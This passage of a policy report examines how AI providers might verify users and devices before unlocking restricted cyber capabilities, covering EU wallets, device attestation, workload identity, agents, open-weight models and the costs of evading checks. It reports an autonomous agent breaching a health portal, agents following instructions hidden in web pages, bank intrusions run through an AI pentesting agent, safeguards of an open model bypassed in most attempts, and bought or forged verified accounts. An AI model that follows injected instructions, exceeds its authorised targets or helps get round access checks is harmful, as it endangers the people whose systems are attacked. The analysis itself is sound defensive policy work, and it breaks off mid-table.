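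The European Commission's *Blueprint for an age verification solution to help protect minors online* records that the second version of the design, in October 2025, added zero-knowledge proofs. In April 2026 the Commission called the app technically ready. Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* reported that month that zero-knowledge proofs were ready to activate on Android but unfinished on iPhones, whose users would instead get batches of single-use proofs, the weaker protection in the third row of the table.

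Some users may not get the stronger protection. *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, points out that the specification says apps and websites "SHOULD" support zero-knowledge proofs, where "SHALL" would have made support compulsory. It also notes that the app excludes people without identity documents or a suitable smartphone.

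Seven countries are piloting the app, and the Commission expects it to be available across the EU by the end of 2026. Germany will not use it and plans to check ages through its wallet instead. The EU's proposed Kids Act, which is separate from the US bill of that name, would make such checks far more common. It would ban children under 13 from social media. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the act's age checks would extend to AI services and that, in the long term, they would be done through identity wallets. If the act passes, AI companies may have to accept wallet proofs from ordinary European users. They would then have much of the software they need to accept other credentials.

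The app could prove accreditation with little technical change, since "accredited penetration tester" is a yes-or-no fact like "over 18". But it would give testers less anonymity than it gives people proving their age. Hundreds of millions of Europeans are over 18, so proving it reveals almost nothing about who someone is, while a national register of testers might have a few hundred names. Providers of restricted features also don't want anonymous users, because they need to trace misuse to a person. A pseudonym that stays the same at one provider might let it ban users without knowing their names, but for now a zero-knowledge proof is much better suited to enforcing an age limit on an ordinary chatbot than to deciding who may use a model to write exploits.

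### Tying the credential to a phone

A signed credential is a file that anyone can copy. Two bindings stop a thief from using the copy. One ties the credential to a key, and the other ties the key to a genuine wallet on an uncompromised device.

The first binding is the public key that the issuer put into the signed document. As in a passkey login, the wallet signs a fresh challenge with the matching private key, so a copied credential is useless without that key. The signature also covers the particular transaction, so a provider that receives the tester's proof cannot use it to pose as the tester to a second provider.

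Many wallets store the private key in the phone's secure hardware. Germany's wallet stores it in secure modules on the wallet provider's servers, and the holder unlocks it with both the phone and a PIN. The provider cannot use the key on its own. This design depends less on the quality of each phone's security chip, but the provider's server must verify that each request to use the key comes from the right phone.

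The second binding guards against a fake wallet app, which could show the tester a harmless request while approving a different one, or record the PIN. Before an issuer signs a credential, and in some designs each time the wallet uses its key, somebody has to check that the app is the real wallet and that nobody has tampered with the phone. Device attestation makes these checks, which is why Germany's guidelines require the wallet's server to check Google's verdicts on Android phones.

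A provider that adopts wallets to avoid judging devices therefore still depends on device checks, which the wallet provider carries out. The German wallet runs only on iPhones and Android phones, because a browser cannot yet reach the secure hardware it needs. A tester whose only phone runs a modified operating system may be unable to hold even a genuine credential. People disagree about whether Apple and Google should have this much influence over a European public service.

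As with any attested phone, the bindings give the provider no evidence about the laptop the tester may be working on. They also cannot stop a holder from willingly sharing access to their wallet. The German government says it can prosecute people who do this but cannot technically prevent it.

### How many people have a wallet

EU law requires member states to offer citizens and residents at least one wallet within 24 months of the first detailed rules. According to RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, those rules took effect on 24 December 2024, so the deadline is 24 December 2026. Most countries will miss it. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three of the 27 had delivered by mid-September. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker on the website of iGrant, which sells wallet software, covers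 37 countries. On 26 October it also listed three in production, along with eight public pilots and 22 closed ones.

Latvian official Gatis Ozols was even more pessimistic, saying that practically no country would be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The difference probably depends on whether an app without full certification counts. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still consulting on a draft certification scheme in April 2026, and Daily Baltic reports that the Commission had not finished the requirements by December.

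The wallets people can install vary widely between countries. *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reported in September that Romania had launched an app called ROWallet. Denmark's AltID can verify age and identity but does not yet do everything an EU wallet must. Poland's existing state app, mObywatel, has nearly 10 million users, and Poland has promised to add the EU functions by the end of the year. Sweden plans to put a first version on a test platform in December. Estonia has long been a leader in digital identity, but it only began to look for a supplier in May 2026, and RIA, the authority in charge, estimated that the contract could take about a year.

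Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027 with about 40 partners from business, research and government, according to *d-you* (2026), a press release from the digital ministry (BMDS). Heeger and Steiner (2026), in *Das Soll-alles-können-Projekt*, warn of a difficult start because the first version has reduced functions and users need the PIN for their identity card. People can easily lose a PIN they seldom use, so some honest applicants may prefer to photograph a passport.

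Wallets also have to work with services in other countries. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* describes a testing round in which participants' systems worked with one another in 74% of 570 tests, but with the EU's own reference software in only 44% of 101. Fewer than a quarter of member states took part with working wallet apps. Some failures are expected because developers run such tests to find faults, but a provider that accepted wallets from all 27 countries today would have many failed logins.

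Acceptance is also limited. RIA says that public services must accept wallets from the end of 2026, and some private firms in fields such as banking, telecommunications, health and energy must do so from the end of 2027. AI providers are not among its examples. A provider could choose to accept wallets, but it would first have to register as a relying party, and the first version of Estonia's register, for example, will not be ready until the end of 2026 or early 2027.

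### Who could sign a profession

EU wallets are open to many kinds of issuer. Germany will let companies, associations and other organisations issue credentials, as well as public bodies. EU law also requires that approved issuers be able to check professional qualifications and licences against official records, where a public body keeps them. That should work well for doctors, but penetration testers usually have no state register, and the evidence Anthropic accepts from them, such as CREST accreditation, comes from private organisations.

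Few professional credentials exist in wallets so far. Germany opened its test environment to credentials beyond basic identity in April 2026, according to the government's answer to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag. The government expects the first documents in d-you to be the driving licence, the social security card and the pension card, with educational certificates later. Security certification bodies often issue digital badges that an employer can look up online. These badges are useful evidence, but anyone can copy a badge that is only a link, and nothing ties it to the holder's phone.

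| Fact about the tester | Possible issuer | What exists now | What the provider still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name | Government | Wallets in a few EU countries; mobile licences in some US states | Whether it has banned this person before |
| Testing certificate | The body that ran the exam | Public registers and badges, rarely in wallet form | Whether the certificate is enough for the feature requested |
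| Membership of a testing team | Employer | Company login systems | Whether the employer deserves trust |
| Permission to test a system | The system's owner | Contracts and letters | Whether the signer owns the system, and whether requests stay within the permission |

A client's signed permission would be the most useful of these for a freelancer, but it is also the furthest from existing. The client could issue a credential naming the tester, the servers and the last day of the test. If the provider saw requests aimed at another network, it would have a clear reason to stop helping. But the provider would also have to check that the client controlled those servers, or a criminal could write the permission themselves.

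A valid signature on any credential proves who signed it, but not that the signer was careful or honest. A front company could issue a validly signed "accredited penetration tester" credential to each of its employees. The provider therefore needs a list of issuers it accepts and a way to remove careless ones. The *Know Your Scientist* proposal for biology already makes universities answer for the scientists they vouch for, and a wallet credential would be a convenient way to vouch for them. The university would have to cancel the credential when a scientist left, or issue credentials that expire after a few days.

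However, providers don't have to wait for professional credentials. A tester could prove their name with a wallet and link to a public register, where the provider would look for the same name. Anthropic already invites applicants for its lowest tier to supply such links. People share names, so the provider might need a second detail, such as a membership number that the register's operator confirms by email.

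### Whether to accept a wallet instead of a passport scan

If wallets were common, the case for accepting them would be strong. The tester would prove their identity once, to a government that already knows them, instead of once per provider. The providers and Persona would hold fewer images of passports and faces that could be stolen. To apply under a false identity, someone would have to deceive the issuer or obtain a real person's phone and PIN, whereas now a good enough forged document and a convincing fake selfie might be enough.

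Relying on one credential everywhere also means that a single failure can affect many providers. If a criminal persuades an issuer to put a false identity in a wallet, every provider that trusts the issuer will accept it, whereas separate checks give each provider its own chance to notice a problem. Separate checks are not very independent when the same vendor examines the same passport, so in that case providers would lose less by giving them up.

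Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts digital IDs yet. The EU's age app uses the Digital Credentials API, a common interface that lets websites request credentials from a wallet, and an AI provider could use it for other credentials too. Beyond the software, the harder work would probably be maintaining the list of trusted issuers in each country, keeping up with the EU's 27 national rollouts, and deciding what to do about the many customers in places with no wallet.

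A wallet would add little security at first because of those customers. The EFF notes that Sweden does not require its citizens to have an identity card or passport, and that refugees and homeless people often lack the documents an electronic ID depends on. Most security testers do have a passport, but many live outside Europe and the US. To serve them, a provider would have to keep accepting passport scans, and forgers would keep submitting fake ones. Accepting wallets as an alternative would make applying easier for honest people in a few countries, but it would keep out more criminals only where the provider could refuse all other identity evidence. With so few wallets in use, a provider that did so now would mostly turn away honest applicants.

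## Which routes to dangerous capabilities a device check covers

A wallet proof, a phone's signature and a security key all depend on a person holding a device. Much use of AI models involves no such device, or puts another company between the device and the provider. An attacker who cannot pass a device check can look for a route without one.

### Eight routes to a model

The freelance tester could put the same question about an exploit to a model in at least eight ways.

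| Route | Is an attesting user device present? | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Yes | The provider, through Apple's or Google's attestation |
| Browser | A device is present, but a website learns little beyond the model of a security key | The provider checks the key; an employer can check a laptop it manages |
| Desktop coding tool | Often, though the tool may run on a remote server or in a virtual machine | The employer; in principle the provider, on recent Macs |
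| API call from a server | No | The provider can check the server's identity instead |
| Cloud marketplace | Usually not | The cloud company knows the account holder |
| Third-party product built on the model | Yes, but it connects to the product's maker | The product's maker |
| AI agent acting for a user | Perhaps when the user starts the task, but not while the agent works | The provider, at the start; afterwards, whoever runs the agent |
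| Open-weight model | Nothing asks for one | Nobody, on owned machines; a cloud company, on rented ones |

Attestation works best in the phone app, where the hardware can sign every request. Even there, it does not cover every user, because some phones no longer get the security updates that Google's strongest label requires.

Most security work happens on computers, where coverage is worse. Microsoft requires a TPM for Windows 11, so a large share of office PCs could in principle sign a record of how they started up, but browsers do not pass that record to websites. If an employer checks its own laptops before it lets staff log in, the provider benefits from the check without seeing the evidence.

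Companies also buy the same model through different channels. *앤트로픽 기업 계정 정보 유출 후폭풍⋯클로드 고객 기업들 '노심초사'* (최, 2026), an article from the South Korean outlet iNews24, reports that developers at Naver and Nexon use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while Hanwha Solutions gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock. It also reports that Samsung SDS supplies Claude Enterprise to about 70,000 employees at its own firm and some 20 affiliates. Amazon knows Hanwha's cloud account and Samsung SDS knows its affiliates, but Anthropic may not know the employee or the device.

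A model's provider cannot see the device of someone who uses the model through a third-party product. For example, Airbnb's support assistant handles roughly 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A guest's phone connects to Airbnb, and Airbnb's software sends a separate request to the model, so only Airbnb could ask the phone for attestation.

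Published figures do not show how much each route is used. Anthropic disclosed that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, but that count combines Claude Enterprise, Claude Code, developer tools and cloud sales. Customers of that size are the most likely to run automated systems, so a check that covered only phones would probably miss most of their use.

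### What a server can prove instead

Suppose a security testing firm runs software every night that sends a client's code to a model and asks for possible flaws. No employee is logged in, and the person who set up the job may have left the firm. To decide whether the request is genuine, the model's provider needs evidence that it came from this firm's software, and evidence about an employee's phone would not show that.

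Workload identity supplies that evidence. A workload is a running piece of software, and the cloud platform that hosts it can vouch for which one it is. In the usual design:

1. The software asks its cloud platform for a token, which is a short signed statement.
2. The platform signs a token that names the workload, the service it wants to reach and an expiry time.
3. The software sends the token to the AI provider.
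4. The provider checks the signature against the platform's published key, then compares the contents with a rule that the firm's administrator set earlier.
5. If they match, the provider returns its own short-lived credential, and the software uses that to send requests.

With invented values, the comparison in step 4 might look like this:

| Field | Value in the token | Firm's rule |
|---|---|---|
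| Issuer | The firm's cloud platform | Accept this platform only |
| Subject | testing-firm/nightly-code-review | Accept this workload only |
| Audience | The AI provider | Must name this provider |
| Expiry | 02:15 | Must not have passed |

A token for the firm's website updater, which runs on the same platform, would have a different subject, so the provider would reject it. The firm also has no long-lived API key that an employee could leave in a public code repository.

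The cloud platform here does the job that Apple or Google does for a phone. Its signature covers the workload's name but not what the code does, so an intruder who can edit the nightly job can add their own requests and the platform will still sign for it. Some cloud servers can produce hardware-signed measurements of the software they loaded. Those would reveal a changed program if the provider knew which values to expect, but a firm that updates its code every week would have to supply new values each time.

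| Proof | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The sender has a copy of the key | A thief can use the copy from anywhere |
| Workload identity | The request came from named software on a known platform | An intruder can change that software |
| Linked cloud account | The request came from a cloud account that the provider approved | Anyone with enough rights in the account can send it |
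| Network allowlist | The request came through an approved address | An intruder inside the network has the same address |
| Hardware measurements | Which software the server loaded | The provider may not know the right values |

A linked account suits cloud marketplaces. The provider approves one customer's account number and refuses all others, so the cloud company's billing records help identify the customer. An allowlist, like the one OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber, works well as a second barrier.

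These proofs identify an organisation or its software, so the provider relies on the organisation to record which employee started a job. A provider that wants to trace misuse to a person should require the organisation to keep that record as a condition of server access.

### When an agent does the work

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The person who starts it may do so from an attested device, but the agent may still be sending requests hours after the person switches that device off.

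Suppose the tester asks an agent to check overnight whether last year's exploit works on a test server. Requiring a fingerprint for every request would prevent the agent from working unattended. The tester could instead approve the whole job once with a security key, and the provider could give the agent a credential limited to that server, that kind of work and the next 12 hours. Each request would identify both the tester and the agent. If the agent targeted a hospital's network, the provider could refuse because the credential did not cover it. This limit works only if the provider can identify the target, which is easy when the agent connects to a named server through the provider's own tools and much harder when it writes an exploit that somebody could later use anywhere.

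Verifying the person who starts an agent does not control what the agent does next. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions Australia's statement that an autonomous OpenAI agent breached a government health statistics portal in June. An agent can make a mistake or follow instructions hidden in a web page. A credential that gives the agent only narrow access would limit the harm in such cases, but a more thorough check of the user's passport would not.

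A user can also run one company's coding agent on another company's model. In that case, a device check by the agent's maker may never apply to requests for dangerous capabilities.

### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into a series of South Korean financial companies and stole customers' data. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported on 6 October that the breaches had exposed data on at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 companies and estimated that roughly 100,000 people were affected, according to Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*. Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, reports about 25,000 affected customers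 at Shinhan Bank but only 89 at Hana Bank.

The US security company CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and published its findings on 7 October 2026 in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*. The attacker had left folders open on the internet that contained settings files and records of AI sessions.

The main tool was ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing agent that a Chinese security engineer published this year. It connects to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) explains that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash to find flaws and break in. The attacker also used Claude Code, but ran some of those sessions on Grok 4.6 and on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (Bot Mutiny,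 2026) notes that the model behind the other sessions is unclear. The use of Claude Code therefore does not prove that Anthropic's models took part in the break-ins.

| What the attacker did | Model or tool | What a check by Anthropic or OpenAI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Found flaws and broke in | ARTEX on DeepSeek v4.1-flash | Nothing |
| Ran further coding sessions | Claude Code on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Nothing, since other companies' models produced the answers |
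| Looked for buyers of the data and wrote a résumé | Claude, by CrowdStrike's account | It might have linked the account to a name |

*Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the hacker's main base was a server in Hong Kong and that another server hosted ARTEX. A device check would have had little to examine, because the hacker worked from servers.

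An identity check at DeepSeek could have failed too. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached the model through a reseller, a business that sells access to other companies' models. If so, DeepSeek would have seen the reseller as its customer. A rule that made resellers check their own customers might have left investigators with a name or a payment record. The attacker could have avoided the rule by choosing a reseller in a country without one, or by renting a machine and running GLM-5.3 on it.

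Avis (2026) argues in *Papers at the Front Door* that an identity register would have done no better than the open folders, which led CrowdStrike to the suspect without any register. That is a fair point about this attack, but the folders have not settled who the attacker was. The personal details came from a résumé that the attacker asked an AI to write, and an earlier date of birth in the sessions does not match the age on it. A verified account would have been stronger evidence, unless the attacker had borrowed someone else's document. A more careful attacker would also not leave folders open.

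Better security at the banks would have helped more than either kind of check. Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, told Moon that AI had done "all of it" for a relatively unskilled attacker, including SQL injection, an old technique that inserts database commands into a website's input. Meyers also blamed the poor security of the systems the attacker entered, several of which were side systems for employees or loan brokers. Finding well-known kinds of flaws in neglected systems does not require the newest model, so restricting the newest models would not have protected these firms.

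The developer of ARTEX then stopped releasing public versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). English and Korean derivatives of the code stayed available. A company that publishes a model's weights would have the same difficulty withdrawing them later.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without an account, so the developer has no login where it could check the user's device. Device checks on hosted models are therefore most useful for capabilities that open-weight models do not yet have.

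Closed models' lead over open ones has been shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would repeat the more recent jump by Claude Mythos Preview.

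By September an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had come close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier as the first model able to build complete exploits by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities to do this. It found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic published the paper and competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, so the comparison of safeguards deserves some caution. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar view of the model's abilities, calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

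Removing the safeguards altogether costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). The committees found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

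Airbnb's support assistant runs on customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, hosted on a US company's infrastructure. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so the developer had no customer relationship in which to carry out a know-your-customer (KYC) check. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models inside a product, among the committees' recommendations. A bank could use one to learn which models its suppliers run, but an attacker would have no reason to file one.

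Genians, a South Korean security firm, found signs that Kimsuky, a state-backed hacking group linked to North Korea, had used and experimented with models on the group's own machines. The OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes the group as deploying them to automate attacks, which is a stronger claim than Genians' wording supports.

A check on hosted models delays access to dangerous capabilities. If the gap of four to seven months between hosted and downloadable models holds, people will be able to download the abilities that a provider restricts in December 2026 between April and July 2027. Defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws. Each new hosted model starts a new delay, so a permanent check would keep restricting access to the newest abilities for as long as the leading companies stay ahead.

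Slow approval does more harm when the lead is short. Even if Anthropic met its two-week target for Red Team applications, the review would use up roughly 7% to 12% of the lead. Meanwhile, an honest testing firm would be waiting for a tool it needs before criminals have an equivalent.

Providers should also loosen a restriction when an open model catches up. Refusing the ability to a freelance tester then hinders the tester and barely slows a criminal. Price will not deter the criminal, because open models are much cheaper to run, as The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes. The criminal must still set up the model or find a reseller who will not ask questions. A provider could reasonably stop requiring proof of profession for such an ability but keep its logs and its power to suspend accounts.

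### Cloud companies as another checkpoint

The most capable open-weight models are generally too large for an ordinary laptop, so many people who run them rent hardware from a cloud company. That company is then one of the few businesses that could ask who they are.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify customers who use more than a set amount of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. The companies would also have to watch for fraud, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile, and the government could order them to refuse particular customers. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI chips.

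Egan and Heim preferred customer checks by cloud companies to relying only on export controls for chips, because a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time, but an exported chip can't be recalled. Cloud companies also already track how many chip-hours each customer uses, for billing. Egan and Heim said the checks should confirm that each customer is a legitimate legal entity, in case an AI system tried to rent computers for itself.

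Their scheme was aimed at companies that train very large models, and they left the running of finished models outside its scope. The amounts involved are far apart. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations for reports about foreign customers' training runs. Suppose that an AI chip rents for $3 an hour and performs 10^15 operations a second. If removing a model's safeguards costs $3,000, that pays for 1,000 chip-hours:

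1,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations = 3.6 × 10^21 operations

The threshold is about 28,000 times higher, so a scheme that checks only for huge training runs would not detect someone preparing GLM-5.3 for an attack.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, whatever the size of the job, and to report large training runs. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting requirement. The revocation did not affect the identity requirement's legal basis, a separate order from January 2021.

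Even a finished rule of this kind would not bind cloud companies outside the US or reach people who own their hardware. Extending it to every customer would also mean checking students, hospitals and small firms that rent chips for ordinary work. A cloud company could verify their names, but it normally sees how much computing a customer uses and not what the customer's model produces, so it could not tell the tester's overnight run from a thief's. Verified names would mainly help the police after an attack.

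Companies that resell access to models are better placed to apply controls because the requests pass through their systems. A reseller could verify its customers and also detect prompts that direct a model to break into a bank. Model providers could require both by contract and cut off resellers that don't comply. They couldn't enforce these requirements on a reseller that runs open-weight models on its own machines, so the requirements would have to come from the law of the country where it operates.

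## How the checks are evaded and what evasion costs

An attacker who wants a provider's newest model, rather than a downloadable one that is months behind, has to get past the provider's checks. They could forge a passport, but using someone else's genuine passport, with or without the owner's consent, is often easier. Sellers already offer accounts whose owners have passed a check.

### What each kind of evasion defeats

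| Kind of evasion | Effect on an identity check | Effect on a device check |
|---|---|---|
| A willing or paid person passes the check for someone else | Defeats it | Defeats it if that person also supplies the phone |
| A rented or stolen account | Defeats it, because the owner has already passed | A rented account can come with its device; a stolen password alone fails |
| A forged document or face | Defeats it | None |
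| A real device operated for someone else | Defeats it only if the device's owner has passed one | Defeats it |
| A compromised attestation key | None | Defeats it until the platform vendor revokes the key |
| A change of apparent location | None | None, but it gets round limits by country |

Evasion is hardest to detect when a real person takes part. If an attacker pays a stranger to verify an account, the passport is genuine, the selfie matches it and the phone has not been tampered with. The only deception is about who will type the requests, which neither the identity check nor the device check covers.

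There is some evidence that people sell ways around identity checks. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reports that the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found Claude accounts in the names of Indonesian residents on sale for 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340), depending on the subscription. The sellers did not promise that Anthropic would leave the accounts open. An unconfirmed viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote described a 1,500-kilometre motorcycle trip to pay villagers on Sumatra to sit for the check. Similar trade exists outside AI, and DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a market in which fraudsters buy accounts that have already passed a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

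Forgery is common too, though most of it is crude. Persona, which checks documents for both Anthropic and OpenAI, rejected more than 27 million selfies as fraudulent across all its customers in the first half of 2026. Antipov reports that 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated image. Persona can count only the fakes it caught, so the number that got through is unknown.

There is less evidence about devices. Apple and Google both estimate how many keys or certificates a phone has recently obtained, probably because some phones work on behalf of other machines. Google (2024) also announced "less spoofable" verdicts, which implies that people had spoofed the earlier ones, but the announcement gives no figure for how often.

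Users usually disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection seem to come from another country. OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had used VPNs while posing as an Israeli think tank, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. An identity check can expose this disguise. In Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), users describe losing accounts that had worked until they showed a Russian passport. A device check would not have helped Anthropic here, because a phone used in Russia can still pass as genuine.

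### Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

The largest case a provider has described is commercial copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. They collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

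It matters for restricted features that security research programmes, along with educational and start-up accounts, were among the pathways people most often exploited to set up such accounts. It also matters that the traffic ran through Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds, where there is no phone to attest.

Anthropic still traced the campaigns, using shared payment methods, coordinated timing, network addresses and technical details of the requests. It linked DeepSeek's campaign to specific researchers. But the pattern was visible because the requests were numerous and repetitive. Someone who needs help with one exploit is much harder to detect this way.

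Anthropic published this in February 2026 and began asking selected users for a photo ID and a live selfie in April. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* expected the change to make access considerably harder in theory, since a live face is harder to fake than a phone number. The market has survived, as the Indonesian accounts show. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that the investigation ChinaTalk published found access resold for as little as 10% of the official price. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* found discounts of 70% to 90% and named fraudulent registration as one reason the trade thrives. Some of the cheapest offers rely on stolen credentials or secretly substitute a weaker model, so buyers can't be sure of getting the capability they paid for.

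Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, about 16 times as many. These totals cover every kind of violation and depend on how hard Anthropic looks, so they are not a count of fraud. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose, from about 3% in both halves of 2025 to about 11%. Either Anthropic is banning more honest users by mistake or it is more willing to admit its errors.

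### What happened when countries imposed age checks

Age checks provide far more data, because whole countries have introduced them at once. Since July 2025, UK law has required strong checks, such as estimating age from a face or matching against photo ID, before people can see pornography and some other harmful material. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, counts over 69 million checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025. Daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. The real fall may be smaller, because daily users of VPN apps rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million and the traffic data miss some of them.

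Estimates of how many children get round age checks differ widely. In Ofcom's research, 5% of children aged 13 to 17 said they had got past a strong check in the previous 12 months. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 children for the UK government, found that 39% of those aged 11 to 17 had got round an age check at least once. The figures differ mainly because BMG Research also counted tick boxes and typed birth dates. Both rely on children admitting that they got round a check.

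The children's methods resemble those of the account sellers, but without payment. About 24% of all children in the BMG survey had pretended to be older. Of these, 45% gave a false date of birth, 11% used a parent's or relative's ID, and 6% altered an image or wore a disguise. So about 3% of all children had used a relative's ID, roughly twice as many as had altered an image or worn a disguise. In addition, 10% of all children had changed their apparent location. Ofcom adds that parents and older siblings sometimes complete the check for a child, and that some children use an account they share with an adult who has passed.

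Many users avoided the checks by going to services that had none. More than half of the children in the BMG survey had chosen a website, app or game to avoid a check. Ofcom tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 and found that 47% of the pornography services they visited had no age check. Traffic grew at 10 of the 17 unchecked sites it followed. Ofcom concludes that the checks work on the sites that apply them properly but not yet across the sector. An AI company that checks its users is in a similar position if people can use resellers or open-weight models without a check.

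Australia's results depended more on how companies ran the checks. Since 10 December 2025, the country has required large social media services to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days and over 300,000 more by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. But when the regulator, eSafety, surveyed families three months in, the share of under-16s with an account had fallen only from 52.4% to 42.1%. About half of the teenagers still on the apps said nobody had checked their age, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*.

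Some platforms also let children repeat the same check until they passed, as eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) found. Repetition rapidly weakens a check. If a fake has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

Anthropic lets users retry a failed document photo, which does little harm if a reviewer or an automated rule checks the whole series of attempts and not only the last one.

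### How much Android attestation is in use

Device checks have had no comparable national trial. In *AttestLens*, MacDonald and Herwig (2026) searched the code of 125,421 Android apps from April 2025 for references to Play Integrity or to SafetyNet, the service it replaced. About 90% had neither. Among 12,847 banking apps, only 2.5% referred to Play Integrity. The search would have missed any banks that inspect Android's hardware certificates directly, and it could not show whether a bank's server acts on Play Integrity's verdict.

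These figures add to the doubts about Google's claim that apps with Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use. About 9% of apps with at least a million downloads referred to Play Integrity, compared with 2% of a random sample, and a company with a popular app is more likely to have a security team and other defences. Google also gave the same 80% figure in December 2024, before it moved all apps to the harder-to-spoof verdicts on newer phones, and in November 2025, after the move. Measuring the effect of attestation itself would require comparing similar apps with and without it, or the same app before and after adopting it.

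### The cheapest route sets the price

An attacker can choose among all these kinds of evasion, and will compare their costs. Each route has a cost with three parts:

cost of a route = identity cost + device cost + (chance of getting caught × loss if caught)

An attacker can take the cheapest route around the checks, so a control helps only if it raises the lowest cost across all routes.

Suppose an attacker wants the same help with validating an exploit that the freelance tester has, and the provider checks a passport and a selfie but no device. The numbers here are invented to show how the model works. Only the $150 for a verified account has some basis, since it falls within the range HK01 found for ordinary accounts. The lone amateur loses $1,000 if caught, in wasted work and legal trouble. The state-backed team loses $100,000, because exposure could ruin an operation.

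| Route | Lone amateur | State-backed team |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a verified account | 150 + 0 + 20% × 1,000 = **$350** | 150 + 0 + 20% × 100,000 = $20,150 |
| Pay somebody to pass the check | 400 + 0 + 25% × 1,000 = $650 | 10,000 + 0 + 5% × 100,000 = $15,000 |
| Forge a document and a face | 500 + 0 + 30% × 1,000 = $800 | 2,000 + 0 + 10% × 100,000 = **$12,000** |

The amateur buys an account for $150. The team could do the same, but the seller might be careless or talk, so the team prefers a good forgery that nobody else knows about.

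The provider now considers three controls. Better document checks would make forgery ten times as expensive. A login key tied to the phone used in the identity check would add $250 to the cost of every evasion route, because each account would need its own phone. Closer monitoring would double an evader's chance of getting caught.

| Control added | Amateur's cheapest route | Team's cheapest route |
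|---|---|---|
| None | $350, bought account | $12,000, forgery |
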